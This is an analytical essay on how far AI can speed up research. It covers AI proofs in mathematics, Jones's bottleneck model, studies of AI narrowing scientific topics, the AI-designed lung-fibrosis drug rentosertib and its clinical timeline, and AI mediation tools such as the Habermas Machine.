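Famous open problems are a little like fish in an overfished sea. Whoever solves one first gets the credit, and everyone else loses a chance to learn by solving it. A company that held back so that people could catch up might lose to a competitor. People can still look for a proof they understand after a problem is solved, though, and it helps to know that one exists. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have unpacked an AI proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. One mathematician called the proof's implications "staggering".

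More than 7,000 people signed the medallists' statement within a week, but Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, did not. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, agrees that mathematics is in crisis and that people learn a lot from problems they fail to solve. When he was about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and discovered a pattern instead. The gaps between the squares 1, 4, 9 and 16 are 3, 5 and 7, and the gaps between those are always 2. Cubes and higher powers have a similar pattern, and finding this himself helped him when he later studied it properly.

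But Gowers doesn't accept that understanding is every mathematician's goal. Some mainly want to solve problems and see understanding as the way to do it, while others see it the other way round. He thinks having both has been good for mathematics, and he didn't want to tell a large fraction of his colleagues, or himself, that their attitude was wrong.

*Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), on the site Proofs and Prompts, contains sharper criticism. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, points out that people already rely on theorems they don't fully understand. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, fills thousands of pages, more than any one person can absorb. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees with the medallists about understanding but thinks they criticize their own profession too little. He argues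 that universities have spent decades rewarding mathematicians for the number of papers they publish, so it would be strange to blame machines for being very good at producing results.

Doğan's criticism seems right. More people would explain machines' proofs if universities rewarded that as much as finding new ones. Nguyen's comparison is less convincing for a proof that nobody has read. At least one person once understood each part of the classification of finite simple groups and could explain it to somebody who needed to adapt it.

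### Why brilliant machines may speed up research only a little

Most research involves much more than thinking. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, treats any research project as a large number of tasks, some done by people and some by machines, which include microscopes and particle accelerators as well as AI. In this model, the speedup from better machines depends on the share of tasks that machines do, how much they get done at those tasks, and θ (theta), a number that measures how badly a slow task holds back the rest.

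If *n* equally important tasks have outputs *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on, the rate of progress is proportional to

((*r*₁^θ + *r*₂^θ + … + *r*ₙ^θ) ÷ *n*)^(1/θ).

This is a kind of average, and θ decides which kind. Suppose a project has only two tasks, each with an output of 1, and a machine then makes one of them 100 times as productive:

| θ | Type of average | Rate of progress, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
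| 1 | Ordinary average | 50.5 times |
| 0 (as a limit) | Geometric mean | 10 times |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 1.98 times |
| Minus infinity | The slower task decides everything | No change |

Jones mostly uses θ = −1. Progress then works like a series of steps that must happen one after another, so their times add up. Making one of two equally long steps instantaneous only halves the total time.

He assumes that machines account for a third of research spending, since wages make up about two-thirds in the United States and other rich countries. Suppose a laboratory spends $1 million on machines and $2 million on people. At θ = −1, if it has divided its budget as well as possible, the machine tasks also cause a third of the delay. If the machines became infinitely productive, that third would disappear, and the work would go 1.5 times as fast. The laboratory would also no longer need to spend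 $1 million on machines, so it could spend $3 million on people instead of $2 million, which would speed up their tasks by another 1.5 times. The total is

1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25.

If infinitely capable machines did only the tasks that machines do now, they would therefore little more than double the rate of progress. If AI did only half of those tasks, and things like microscopes and buildings did the rest without improving, AI would remove only a sixth of the delay, and progress would be 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44 times as fast.

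Much larger gains become possible once AI takes over work that people now do. If it takes over 25% of human tasks, the remaining human tasks cause three-quarters of two-thirds, or half, of the original delay, and the ceiling is 2 × 2 = 4. If it takes over 90%, a fifteenth of the original delay remains, and the ceiling is 15 × 15 = 225.

These ceilings assume that every machine, including laboratory equipment, becomes infinitely productive. The last column of the table uses the same formula but assumes that half of the existing machine tasks don't improve.

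| Share of human tasks that AI takes over | Ceiling if all machines improve | Ceiling if half of existing machine tasks don't |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times | 1.44 times |
| 25% | 4 times | 2.25 times |
| 50% | 9 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 225 times | 18 times |
| 100% | No ceiling | 36 times |

Jones defines transformative AI as AI that makes progress ten times as fast, because the Industrial Revolution raised economic growth by a factor of about 10 to 20. AI would have to take over at least about half of human research tasks to do this, however good it was at them. If it took over 60%, machines would need to be about 100 times as productive as now, and at 80%, about ten times. So beyond a certain point, an AI that can do most research tasks fairly well helps more than one that does only some of them brilliantly. Dario Amodei bases his forecast for biology on a "country of geniuses in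 a datacenter", but even that couldn't deliver the tenfold speed-up if more than half of human research tasks had to happen outside a computer.

Nearly all the tasks in pure mathematics can be done on a computer. Jones therefore expected in 2025 that very capable AI could multiply progress there enormously, but that drug development and particle physics might speed up only modestly. The results of 2026 fit his prediction about mathematics.

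The medallists' objection also fits into the model. AI can already do much of the work of proving theorems, but for people to understand them, somebody still has to read and explain the proofs. Suppose mathematicians spend half their effort finding proofs and half digesting them. If AI found every proof instantly, understanding could grow at most four times as fast, since half the delay would disappear and people would have twice as much time for digesting. AI could raise that limit by also helping to explain proofs.

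Even a speed-up of 1.44 times matters, because growth compounds. It would raise Jones's starting figure for productivity growth from 1.8% to about 2.6% a year. After 150 years, living standards would be about 47 times as high as today, rather than about 15 times.

### Where θ comes from, and what the model leaves out

The results depend heavily on θ. If θ were −½ instead of −1, the ceiling with 90% of human tasks automated would be 3,375 times instead of 225. Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones estimated θ in 2019 by studying how the abilities of team members combine in hundreds of scientific and technological fields. They found that θ was negative in every field, and about −1 in the typical one. At θ = −1, a team with one researcher who scores 9 and another who scores 1 performs like a team of two people who each score 1.8, far below the average of 9 and 1, which is 5.

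This is only indirect evidence about AI, because the study compared people, not machines, and a weak co-author may weaken a paper in ways that a slow machine doesn't slow a laboratory. Jones also supports the estimate with examples. Inverting one large matrix by hand would take him a lifetime, and his computer does it in a minute, but economists' understanding of the economy hasn't improved nearly as much. AlphaFold made one step in drug design vastly faster without making the whole process much faster. These examples make a positive θ hard to believe, though they aren't precise enough to distinguish −1 from −½.

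Jones's model is too optimistic in some ways. It assumes that a laboratory can use the money it saves to speed up its slowest tasks, but money can't make a patient's bones weaken faster. For a drug that takes four years of thinking and eight of waiting, the ceiling on the speed-up is therefore 1.5 times, not 2.25. The ceilings also describe only the immediate effect. If each discovery makes the next one harder, as falling research productivity suggests, the speed-up will fade.

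Bottlenecks can appear again when results from different fields combine. Curing cancer would extend people's lives less than one might hope, because many of those it saved would later die of heart disease or dementia. Similarly, industries that improve slowly hold back overall economic growth.

In other ways the model may be too pessimistic. It assumes a fixed list of tasks, but researchers sometimes find a way to skip a slow task, as the SABRE team did by replacing fractures with bone density as a trial outcome. An AI good at finding such substitutes could do more for medicine than the table suggests.

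The model also assumes that laboratories spend their budgets to make as much progress as possible. But scientists have careers to think about, and what helps a scientist's career may not help science.

### More papers on fewer topics

Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) looked for this kind of conflict in 41.3 million papers from six natural sciences, published between 1980 and 2025. Their study, *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, appeared in *Nature* in 2026. They trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI, and found about 311,000.

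Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't, received 4.84 times as many citations, and became leaders of research projects 1.37 years earlier. But their papers covered a narrower range of subjects. Hao and colleagues used another language model to place each paper at a point in a space where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They then measured how far batches of papers spread out in that space. Batches of AI papers typically spread 4.63% less than batches of other papers, and AI papers were less spread out in more than 70% of over 200 subfields.

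The most likely reason is that AI needs data. Scientists who want to use it choose subjects with plenty of data, which tend to be subjects that many people have already studied. That is sensible for each scientist, but if everyone does it, nobody may be working on a neglected question that turns out to matter, such as whether bacteria cause stomach ulcers.

The study found that teams that used AI had 31% fewer junior scientists on average. This result is more worrying for the medallists, who want to protect the training of young researchers. Juniors who used AI were more likely to go on to lead projects, but there may be fewer starting positions for junior scientists.

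Some of these differences probably existed before anyone used AI, since ambitious scientists may be quicker to adopt new tools. Hao and colleagues found that AI users still did better than people with similar early careers, but this comparison can't rule out differences in ambition. The 4.63% narrowing is a difference between AI papers and other papers, not a decline across science as a whole. AI papers were only 0.75% of the total, and if AI helps people write papers they would otherwise never have written, science could cover more ground overall even though each batch of AI papers covers less.

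*When AI Meets Science* (2026), which covered research from 2004 to 2024, also found that AI-based work concentrated on fewer topics. Most of the AI in both studies was older than today's language models, which can suggest what to study as well as analyse the data. Tang and Yang (2026) tested the newer kind in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*. They had AI agents generate 219,655 research ideas and compared these with papers people had written in the same areas. The AI ideas were more like one another, and they stayed much closer to the papers the agents had started from than people's later work did.

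Developers may be able to fix this fault. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) argues in reply that the narrowing is evidence about current tools, and that more capable systems might avoid it by deliberately varying their assumptions and methods. AI agents also have no careers to protect, so a funder who wanted to keep testing an unpopular theory could assign a hundred agents to it, which should be easier than persuading a hundred scientists to risk their jobs.

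*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises results from the economist Joshua Gans's models, in which AI fills in the gaps between things people already know. While AI is only moderately good at this, it makes familiar subjects easier to study, so scientists stick to them. Once it is good enough, they move on to newer questions. If Gans is right, the narrowing that Hao and colleagues found could reverse as AI improves. In his models, however, very capable AI could also slow economic growth, because scientists would spread out so far that knowledge became sparser.

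### Could AI slow science down?

In *Could AI slow science?*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor think AI may worsen an existing problem in science. The number of papers published each year rose about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, but by the measures they review, progress stayed constant or slowed. They compare using AI to produce more papers to adding lanes to a highway when a toll booth is causing the delay.

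In their account, scientists' limited attention is part of the bottleneck. Suppose a field publishes 2,000 papers a year and each scientist has time to read 200, or one in ten. If AI triples the number of papers, each scientist can read only one in thirty. Busy readers tend to fall back on work that is already famous, so an unusual idea from an unknown author becomes less likely to catch on. Each scientist still gains by publishing more, because universities count papers. Like the fishing crews, the scientists overuse a shared resource, in this case attention, and perfectly rational scientists would have the same problem.

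AI can also add errors. Narayanan and Kapoor report that even before chatbots, mistakes in using machine learning had affected more than 600 papers in 30 fields. Another review found that none of the more than 400 papers it covered on diagnosing Covid with AI had produced a clinically useful tool.

They also worry that accurate predictions could keep a bad theory in use. Astronomers who believed that the planets circled the Earth could predict the planets' positions very well by adding another small circle whenever the predictions went wrong. Putting the Sun at the centre didn't make the predictions much better at first, but it gave a far simpler explanation. An AI trained only to predict might have kept adding circles to the old theory.

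The evidence that science has slowed is weaker than the evidence that it has become less efficient. When researchers asked scientists to compare Nobel Prize discoveries from different decades, they judged the later ones about as important as the earlier ones. That fits falling research productivity better than a slowdown, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the overall trend is less clear.

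AI could also help scientists evaluate research faster. It can read far more papers than a person can, so it could help them find the unusual ones. Narayanan and Kapoor mention projects that use AI to look for errors in published papers, and they have worked on tests for AI agents that try to reproduce results automatically. Readers using AI found problems in Masullo's 940 pages within hours, but they were checking a mathematical argument, with all the evidence on the page. To find out whether a biologist's result is real, somebody may have to repeat the experiment, and Narayanan and Kapoor point out that journals and funders currently give people little reason to do that kind of work.

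## Rentosertib: which years AI saved in making a drug

Computers can check even a very long mathematical proof within a day, but checking a drug takes years because somebody has to give it to patients and see what happens to them. Rentosertib is a pill for a fatal scarring of the lungs. AI picked out the protein it acts on and designed the molecule in about 18 months, but even if everything goes well, doctors won't be able to prescribe it until ten or eleven years after the work began.

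### Amodei's compressed century

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei predicts that AI could deliver the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine in 5 to 10 years. He thinks this could include eliminating most cancers, preventing Alzheimer's disease and doubling the human lifespan. The 5 to 10 years start once AI is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and millions of copies of it can order materials and direct experiments. He imagines it doing everything a biologist does, rather than just analysing data.

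His main reason is that a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of the progress in biology. Most are new tools for measuring or changing living things, such as the gene editor CRISPR. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that talent matters more than luck or long experiments. Many could have come sooner. Biologists had known about the bacterial defence system that CRISPR comes from since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a general tool. Since many of the discoveries don't depend on one another, AI could work on them all at once.

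Some of this is also an argument for better reasoning. Amodei says promising work, including the research behind mRNA vaccines, often waits years because other scientists won't support it. Rational funders would presumably have backed more of it, even without AI.

Amodei concedes that cells and animals grow at their own pace, that some data don't exist yet, that some systems are too chaotic to predict, and that laws and habits are hard to change, so he is very sceptical that anyone could fit 100 years of progress into one. But he thinks a really good drug could get through its trials in about a year, as the Covid vaccines did, which would leave time for several attempts within a decade. The comparison with Covid is a little generous. Moderna's trial produced a result within months because so many people were catching the virus, whereas a trial for a disease that worsens over years takes longer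 to show whether a drug works.

### How AI chose the target and the molecule

Rentosertib treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), which stiffens the lungs with scar tissue until the patient can't breathe. More than three million people have it, and half die within about two to four years of diagnosis. The two drugs available when the project began only slow the disease.

Insilico Medicine, a company founded in 2014 to apply AI to drug discovery, began looking for a better target in 2019. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes how a program called PandaOmics combined data on patients' lung tissue with evidence from scientific papers, grant applications and clinical trials, and ranked proteins by how promising they looked as targets. To test the method, the researchers trained it on data from before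 a certain date and checked whether it predicted which targets drug companies took up afterwards. The top-ranked target for IPF was TNIK, an enzyme that cancer researchers knew well but nobody had tried to block in IPF patients.

A second program, Chemistry42, designed molecules to fit a pocket in TNIK. Chemists made the most promising ones and tested them. The early versions blocked TNIK, but they dissolved poorly and liver enzymes broke them down too fast, so the team had to improve them. It chose the final candidate in December 2020 and announced it in February 2021.

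Insilico Medicine's *From Start to Phase 1 in 30 Months* (2022) puts the cost of this stage at about $2.6 million. It says a typical programme takes three to six years and costs $430 million, and calls Insilico's "several orders of magnitude faster and cheaper". By those figures, Insilico's programme was two to four times as fast. The cost comparison is also misleading, because $430 million appears to be a standard estimate that includes the failed projects behind each approved drug, while $2.6 million paid for one project that worked.

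Insilico has repeated this speed in other programmes. Insilico Medicine (2026) reports that its programmes take 12 to 18 months on average to produce a candidate, and now gives the industry's usual time as two and a half to four years. It has chosen 31 candidates so far. Regulators have cleared 13 of them for trials in people, and only rentosertib has reached Phase 3.

### What happened to 71 patients

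In November 2021, eight healthy volunteers in Australia took a tiny dose of rentosertib. A Phase 1 trial began in February 2022 and tested the drug's safety in 78 healthy people. A second trial, in China, had similar results.

In phase 2a, the first test in patients, doctors at 22 Chinese sites gave 71 people with IPF either a placebo or one of three doses of rentosertib for 12 weeks. They measured forced vital capacity, the most air a person can blow out after a deep breath. According to Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF*, the 18 patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98.4 mL (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9), while the 17 on placebo lost an average of 20.3 mL (95% confidence interval from a loss of 116.1 to a gain of 75.6).

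The difference between the two groups is about 119 mL. A rough calculation from the two intervals gives a range of −10 to 250 mL for the true difference, so chance could still explain it. Lung capacity is hard to measure precisely. Two patients' results changed by more than 600 mL between their first two measurements, before treatment could have had any effect. An error of that size in one patient would shift the average of a group of 17 by 35 mL.

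Other IPF drugs have disappointed at this stage or later. Fierce Biotech's *Tvardi's STAT3 inhibitor flunks phase 2 IPF trial amid high dropout rates* reports that patients on Tvardi's drug lost 61 or 103 mL, depending on the dose. The company said that results varied widely within each group and that the placebo group's unexpected results made firm conclusions difficult.

Rentosertib's side effects look manageable but not trivial. *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*, from PUMCH, the lead investigator's hospital in Beijing, says that diarrhoea and liver abnormalities each affected 14.8% of patients, which would be eight of the 54 who took the drug. According to AJMC, a medical journal's news site, these were also the side effects that most often made patients stop treatment, and the results on quality of life were "largely inconclusive".

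Insilico had planned a larger Phase 2b trial next, but Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reports that the company decided to go straight to Phase 3 in China. That trial will compare rentosertib with a placebo in 320 patients over 52 weeks. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that the first patient had taken a dose. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well.

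### Where the ten years go

In 2010 Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly estimated how long each stage of developing a drug usually takes. The table compares their estimates with rentosertib's progress.

| Stage | Dates for rentosertib | Years for rentosertib | Years for a typical drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a target and designing a molecule | August 2019 to February 2021 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
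| Animal tests, manufacturing and the tiny first dose | February 2021 to February 2022 | 1 | 1 |
| Phase 1 | February 2022 to June 2023 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Phase 2 | June 2023 to September 2026 | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| Phase 3 and regulatory review | September 2026 to 2029 or 2030 | 3 to 4 (expected) | 4 |
| Total | | 10 to 11 | 13.5 |

Each stage in the table runs until the next one starts, so it includes any waiting in between. Insilico Medicine's *Preliminary Phase 2a Readout for a Novel Drug* says that Phase 2a enrolment began in April 2023, but the company's later account says June. The trial probably opened in April and enrolled its first patient in June.

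AI clearly shortened only the first stage, which makes up about a seventh of the total. It saved between 1 and 4.5 years, or 8% to 31% of the time the drug would otherwise have taken, depending on which estimate of the usual time is right. Lilly's figures imply a saving of three years, or a little over 20%. They probably understate the saving slightly, because their 4.5 years don't include finding the target.

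Even if AI had found the target and designed the molecule in an afternoon, rentosertib would have been ready only another 18 months sooner. Half of the people diagnosed with IPF when AI chose TNIK had probably died before Phase 3 began.

These figures don't include any time AI saved by picking out TNIK sooner than people would have. If people would have overlooked TNIK for another decade, AI brought this drug forward by much more than three years. Nobody can know how long they would have taken, and the time saved will matter only if the drug works.

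Rentosertib should take about eight years to get from the start of Phase 1 to approval, which also looks fast compared with the average of 10.5 years that BIO, an American trade group, found for drugs in the 2010s. But Insilico skipped a trial, and three or four of the eight years are still a forecast. A rival IPF drug from Boehringer Ingelheim, nerandomilast, entered Phase 3 in late 2022, according to the trade magazine GEN, and the FDA approved it in October 2025. An IPF drug can therefore get from the start of Phase 3 to approval in about three years without a molecule designed by AI.

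Rentosertib's longest delay came between trials. The last Phase 2a patient finished in August 2024, and the first Phase 3 patient started 25 months later, a gap longer than the time it took to find the target and design the drug. In that time Insilico published its results, changed its plans for the next trial and prepared to sell shares in Hong Kong, none of which required waiting to see how patients' lungs changed.

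The two trials in patients involve only 64 weeks of treatment, 12 in Phase 2a and 52 in Phase 3. Most of the remaining time is spent on tasks such as recruiting patients, analysing results and getting permission. Recruitment is especially slow. Phase 2a took nine months to enrol 71 patients at 22 sites, or about one patient per site every three months. At that rate, the same sites would need more than three years to enrol 320 patients. To recruit them in one year, Insilico would need about 75 sites.

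Better organisation could therefore save more time than better molecules, as it could have for the bone-density measure. AI might help with some of this organisation. Teslo mentions choosing sites, matching patients to trials and drafting submissions, but doubts that such help will shorten trials much unless the rules are reformed.

### A trial's chance of success and its speed

Teslo's main objection to Amodei is that better drugs would make trials more likely to succeed, but not faster. Only about 10% of the drugs that enter trials are approved.

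Suppose two companies test IPF drugs in trials of the same design. One drug has a 30% chance of working and the other, thanks to AI, has a 90% chance. Both companies have to find 320 patients and treat them for 52 weeks, so the trials take equally long. The regulator still needs the second trial to find out whether that drug is one of the 10% that fail.

Amodei has a partial answer, because a drug can also be better by having a larger effect. He argues that much of the slowness comes from testing drugs that barely work, since it takes a large trial to distinguish a small benefit from chance. The number of patients needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so a trial that needs 320 patients to detect a benefit of 100 mL needs only 80 to detect one of 200 mL. Recruiting them should take about a quarter of the time.

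But each patient would still need 52 weeks of treatment if the trial aimed to show a benefit lasting a year. A trial of 80 people would also be more likely to miss side effects, as smaller osteoporosis trials would. Monitors can stop a trial early if a drug is working overwhelmingly well, but Teslo points out that this isn't a general solution.

If AI raised the success rate of trials, patients would get more new drugs each year even if every drug took just as long. Suppose 100 drugs enter trials every year, each takes eight years, and 10% succeed. Ten new drugs then reach patients each year. If AI raised the success rate to 30%, then after eight years 30 would reach patients each year. Someone who falls ill in 2045 will care much more about how many treatments exist than about how long each one spent in trials.

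This seems right, and it means AI could greatly improve medicine without shortening any trial. But it would need many more large trials. At the current Phase 3 success rate of about 58%, getting ten drugs approved takes about 17 Phase 3 trials. Even if the rate rose to the 84% that osteoporosis drugs achieve, getting 30 approved would take about 36. Somebody would have to pay for them and find the patients. Teslo expects companies to concentrate on diseases such as cancer, where they can measure results quickly, and to neglect ageing, where it could take decades to show that a drug lengthens healthy life.

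Developing more drugs per year also isn't enough when researchers have to learn from one attempt before making the next. If curing a disease takes three attempts of eight years each, the cure takes 24 years, whereas with one-year trials it would take three. Amodei expects most new treatments to need "a few tries", so his forecast of 5 to 10 years depends on faster trials, at least for the harder diseases.

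Small early trials are the easiest place to start, because their main purpose is to learn how a drug behaves in people. In the United States, both an ethics board and the FDA usually review a drug before its first trial. In Australia, an ethics committee reviews most early trials and the company notifies the regulator, which can still inspect or stop the trials. People in the industry told Teslo that Australian trials start about twice as fast, which may be partly why Insilico gave its first human dose there. Other countries could copy this system without waiting for AI.

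### Testing drugs on simulated bodies

The LessWrong commenter suggested a more radical solution, testing drugs on living mock-ups of the human body. The closest existing thing is an organ chip, a small piece of clear plastic containing channels lined with living human cells. Fluid flows through the channels as blood would, and the cells behave more like a real organ than they do in a dish.

Organ chips can already detect some kinds of harm. In 2022 Lorna Ewart and colleagues at Emulate, which makes the chips, tested 27 drugs on 870 liver chips. The chips flagged 87% of the drugs that damage people's livers and none of the safe ones. This is impressive, though the sample was small and the company had an interest in the result. A liver chip might have given Insilico useful warning of rentosertib's side effects. But it couldn't have shown whether patients would breathe better after a year,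 or revealed a reaction that only one person in 10,000 has.

Computer models work best where researchers have already measured the body thoroughly. In 2008 the FDA accepted a simulation of people with type 1 diabetes in place of animal tests for software that controls insulin pumps. The simulation's developers had built it partly from measurements of how about 200 people processed a meal. Blood sugar responds to food and insulin within hours, so they could repeatedly compare the model with real people. Such comparisons are harder for a disease that scars the lungs over several years. Regulators also accept models of how the body absorbs and breaks down drugs in place of some small trials, such as those that check whether two drugs interact.

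Since December 2022, American law has allowed companies to use organ chips and computer models instead of animals before they first test a drug in people. In April 2025 the FDA announced a plan to phase out many animal tests. But in 2026 a company still has to show in people that its drug works, with a few exceptions such as anthrax treatments, because testing those in people would mean deliberately exposing them to a deadly disease.

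Replacing the animal tests wouldn't have saved rentosertib much time. The whole stage between choosing the molecule and starting Phase 1 took a year, and Fierce Biotech's *Insilico Medicine begins first human trial of its AI-designed drug* reports that the company spent nine months of the preparation on formulating the drug and setting up its manufacture. Only a model good enough to replace trials in patients would save a lot of time.

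A simulated body would have to be extremely accurate to replace human trials. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 candidate drugs work, and the simulation passes 90% of those but also 10% of the rest. It would pass 90 drugs that work and 90 that don't. This would raise the success rate in trials from 10% to 50%, which would be a huge help, but a 50% chance of working isn't enough to justify prescribing a drug without a trial. To be right about 99% of the drugs it passes, the simulation could wrongly pass only about one in every 1,000 drugs that don't work.

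To show that the error rate was that low, researchers would need to test the simulation on roughly 3,000 drugs that had failed in people, and it would have to make no mistakes. They could use fewer drugs if the simulation also predicted details, such as how much each patient's lung capacity would change from month to month, but they would still need measurements of those details from real patients.

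Researchers also need human data to build the model. Teslo notes that most AI systems for drug development learn mainly from animals and from cells in dishes. Rentosertib reduced scarring in mice, but that didn't show whether it would help people. An AI that learned only from mice could become very good at finding drugs that cure mice, but those drugs might not work in people. Better models therefore need more human trials, and Teslo thinks progress can go only as fast as those trials.

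Amodei hopes that AI will eventually reduce this dependence by inventing better experimental models, especially for ageing. That could happen gradually, as each trial improves the model, making the next trial smaller or less necessary. People designed the existing chips and the diabetes simulator without advanced AI, so AI isn't strictly needed for this, but it could combine far more data than any team of people.

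### Is the economy too small?

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Medical AI isn't the bottleneck to medical progress*, think that medicine is limited mainly by the size of the world economy and that this attention to drug discovery and trials is misplaced. Extending life beyond 120 would take something like machines that repair cells molecule by molecule, which would need materials and factories that don't exist yet.

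They give the example of MRI scanners, which nobody could have mass-produced in 1925, even with unlimited spending on medical research. A scanner needs superconducting magnets cooled with liquid helium, which no industry could reliably supply until the middle of the century. It also needs sensitive radio electronics, which engineers developed in the 1940s, and affordable computers fast enough to turn the signals into pictures, which arrived in the 1970s. Most of these technologies came from outside medicine.

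Penicillin is their other main example. Alexander Fleming discovered it in 1928, but it remained a laboratory curiosity until the 1940s. Factories could then grow the mould on a huge scale, partly because engineers had learned from making explosives, aviation fuel and rubber for the war.

Barnett and colleagues conclude that AI will help medicine most by doing every kind of work, including construction, manufacturing and administration. This fits Jones's model, in which the largest gains come when machines take over most of the tasks people now do. Barnett and colleagues have a commercial interest in the idea. Their company, Mechanize, builds training environments for AI that automates software engineering, and it hopes AI will automate the rest of the economy.

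The MRI example is convincing, but it shows that medicine needs inventions from other industries, which isn't quite the same as needing a bigger economy. An economy ten times the size of the one in 1925, with the same technology, couldn't have built a scanner. Growth and invention usually go together, so the distinction may not matter much over a century. Penicillin supports the argument less well. The war expanded industry, but it also made governments want penicillin urgently enough to pay for factories, as the US government later did for vaccines through Operation Warp Speed. If governments had wanted penicillin as much in 1935, patients might have had it years earlier.

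The argument also applies much better to repairing cells than to a drug like rentosertib, an ordinary pill that existing factories can make. A richer world could pay for more trials at more hospitals, which would shorten recruitment. The extra money wouldn't shorten the 52 weeks of treatment, and it might not have shortened the 25 months between trials, when Insilico already had a drug it wanted to test.

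## AI mediators and negotiators: whether software can improve collective decisions

Some of the slowest steps in medicine were negotiations, such as SABRE's with companies over their trial data. AI might speed up such negotiations if it could find terms that everyone would accept.

AI mediation could save a lot of time. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how the United States took 20 years to rewrite its formula for allocating donated kidneys. Experts, patients and campaigners argued over trade-offs such as age against urgency, and both doctors and patient groups praised the result.

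### The Habermas Machine

Researchers at Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine, an AI system that writes a joint statement for people who disagree. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who proposed that rational people would come to agree if they deliberated under ideal conditions. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments on the system with 5,734 people in Britain.

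Typically, five people considered a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and each privately wrote a short opinion. One language model used the opinions to write many draft statements (32, for example). A second model predicted how each person would rank the drafts, based on what that person had written. The system used these predictions in a simulated election to select the best drafts. The group then ranked those drafts and wrote criticisms of the winner. The system used the criticisms to write new drafts, and the group voted again. The process took about 15 minutes per question.

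The simulated election uses a voting rule that stops similar drafts from splitting the vote. If 60% of people prefer a compromise and 40% prefer a one-sided draft, the compromise should win. But in a simple vote between the one-sided draft and two almost identical versions of the compromise, each version might get 30%, and the one-sided draft would win with 40%. When the researchers tested the system with parts removed, they found that people's approval depended mainly on the simulated election.

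They also compared the system with human mediators. In each of 75 groups of six, one randomly chosen member acted as mediator, with some training and a bonus for each statement that the group liked best. The others preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. The margin was modest, and a professional might have done better than these amateurs. But the machine took seconds instead of several minutes.

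To measure agreement, Tessler and colleagues took the difference between the percentages of a group on each side of a question. A group that splits four to one scores 60, and a unanimous group scores 100. Scores rose by about eight points on average. One person joining the majority in a group of five adds 40 points, so this is equivalent to one person switching sides in one of every five groups. In one set of experiments, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement didn't rise among people who only read each other's opinions.

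People's views seem to have converged similarly when they preferred a human mediator's statement. The agreement may therefore have come from mediation itself, which the AI made cheaper.

The researchers repeated the experiment with 200 people chosen to represent the British population, who met online for an hour a week over three weeks. Agreement rose again. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country went from 39% to 51%, and support for reducing the number of prisoners from 60% to 75%. Views on Brexit didn't change.

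### What agreement is worth

These changes of opinion could be improvements or mistakes. The participants heard no expert testimony, and the Habermas Machine can't check facts. If all five members of a group share a false belief about asylum seekers, a statement they all approve of may well repeat it. Real citizens' assemblies usually hear from experts before they deliberate, and Tessler and colleagues say any public use of the system should be part of a larger process.

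Some critics doubt that agreement is the right goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, a 2026 paper, summarises Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation as Habermas understood it. Palomo Hernández adds that the designers' choices about what to optimise, and how to combine opinions, build in a view of what deliberation is for. In the experiments, for example, people in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average. Their opinions got 29% of the weight in the first statements and 36% after the round of criticism. Someone has to decide whether the extra weight is generous or unfair, because better software can't settle that question.

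Agreement also doesn't bind anyone. Five fishing crews could all endorse a statement about leaving enough cod to breed and still overfish the next morning. American cities often didn't keep sending letters that their own trials had shown to work, even though nobody disagreed about the results. A joint statement is most useful when a government has already promised to act on it.

The experiments involved groups of at most five, but newer language models can read a thousand opinions at once. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that people's attention then becomes the limit, because they still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. If a million people spent 15 minutes each on one question, the total would be 250,000 hours, about what 140 people work in a year. *Habermolt* proposes having AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. This would save nearly all of that time,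 but people can't be persuaded by the other side's arguments if they never see them.

Tessler and colleagues also see a gap between the experiments and public decision-making, and call for more technical and empirical work to close it. One difference is that participants had little reason to lie, whereas someone who will lose money from a decision can gain by exaggerating. The Habermas Machine limits this by counting how people rank the drafts and ignoring how strongly they feel. But strength of feeling often matters, as when a night-time building site slightly annoys most of a street and makes life miserable for one family.

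### Paying instead of arguing

Payments can reflect how strongly people feel. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier proposes that everyone have an AI agent that makes deals for them based on what they want. Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

In one of Krier's examples, a delivery truck is about to drive down a street where a child with asthma lives. The residents' agents quote a fee for the fumes, and the truck's agent either pays it or chooses another route. A neighbour in labour could drive through for free. Krier used to live in a part of London that banned through traffic at certain times, which annoyed taxi drivers and shopkeepers. Under his proposal, a taxi driver in a hurry could pay to get through.

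The idea comes from the economist Ronald Coase. According to the Coase theorem, if rights are clear and people can bargain at no cost and with full information, they will reach an efficient outcome, one with the largest total benefit, no matter who holds the rights at first.

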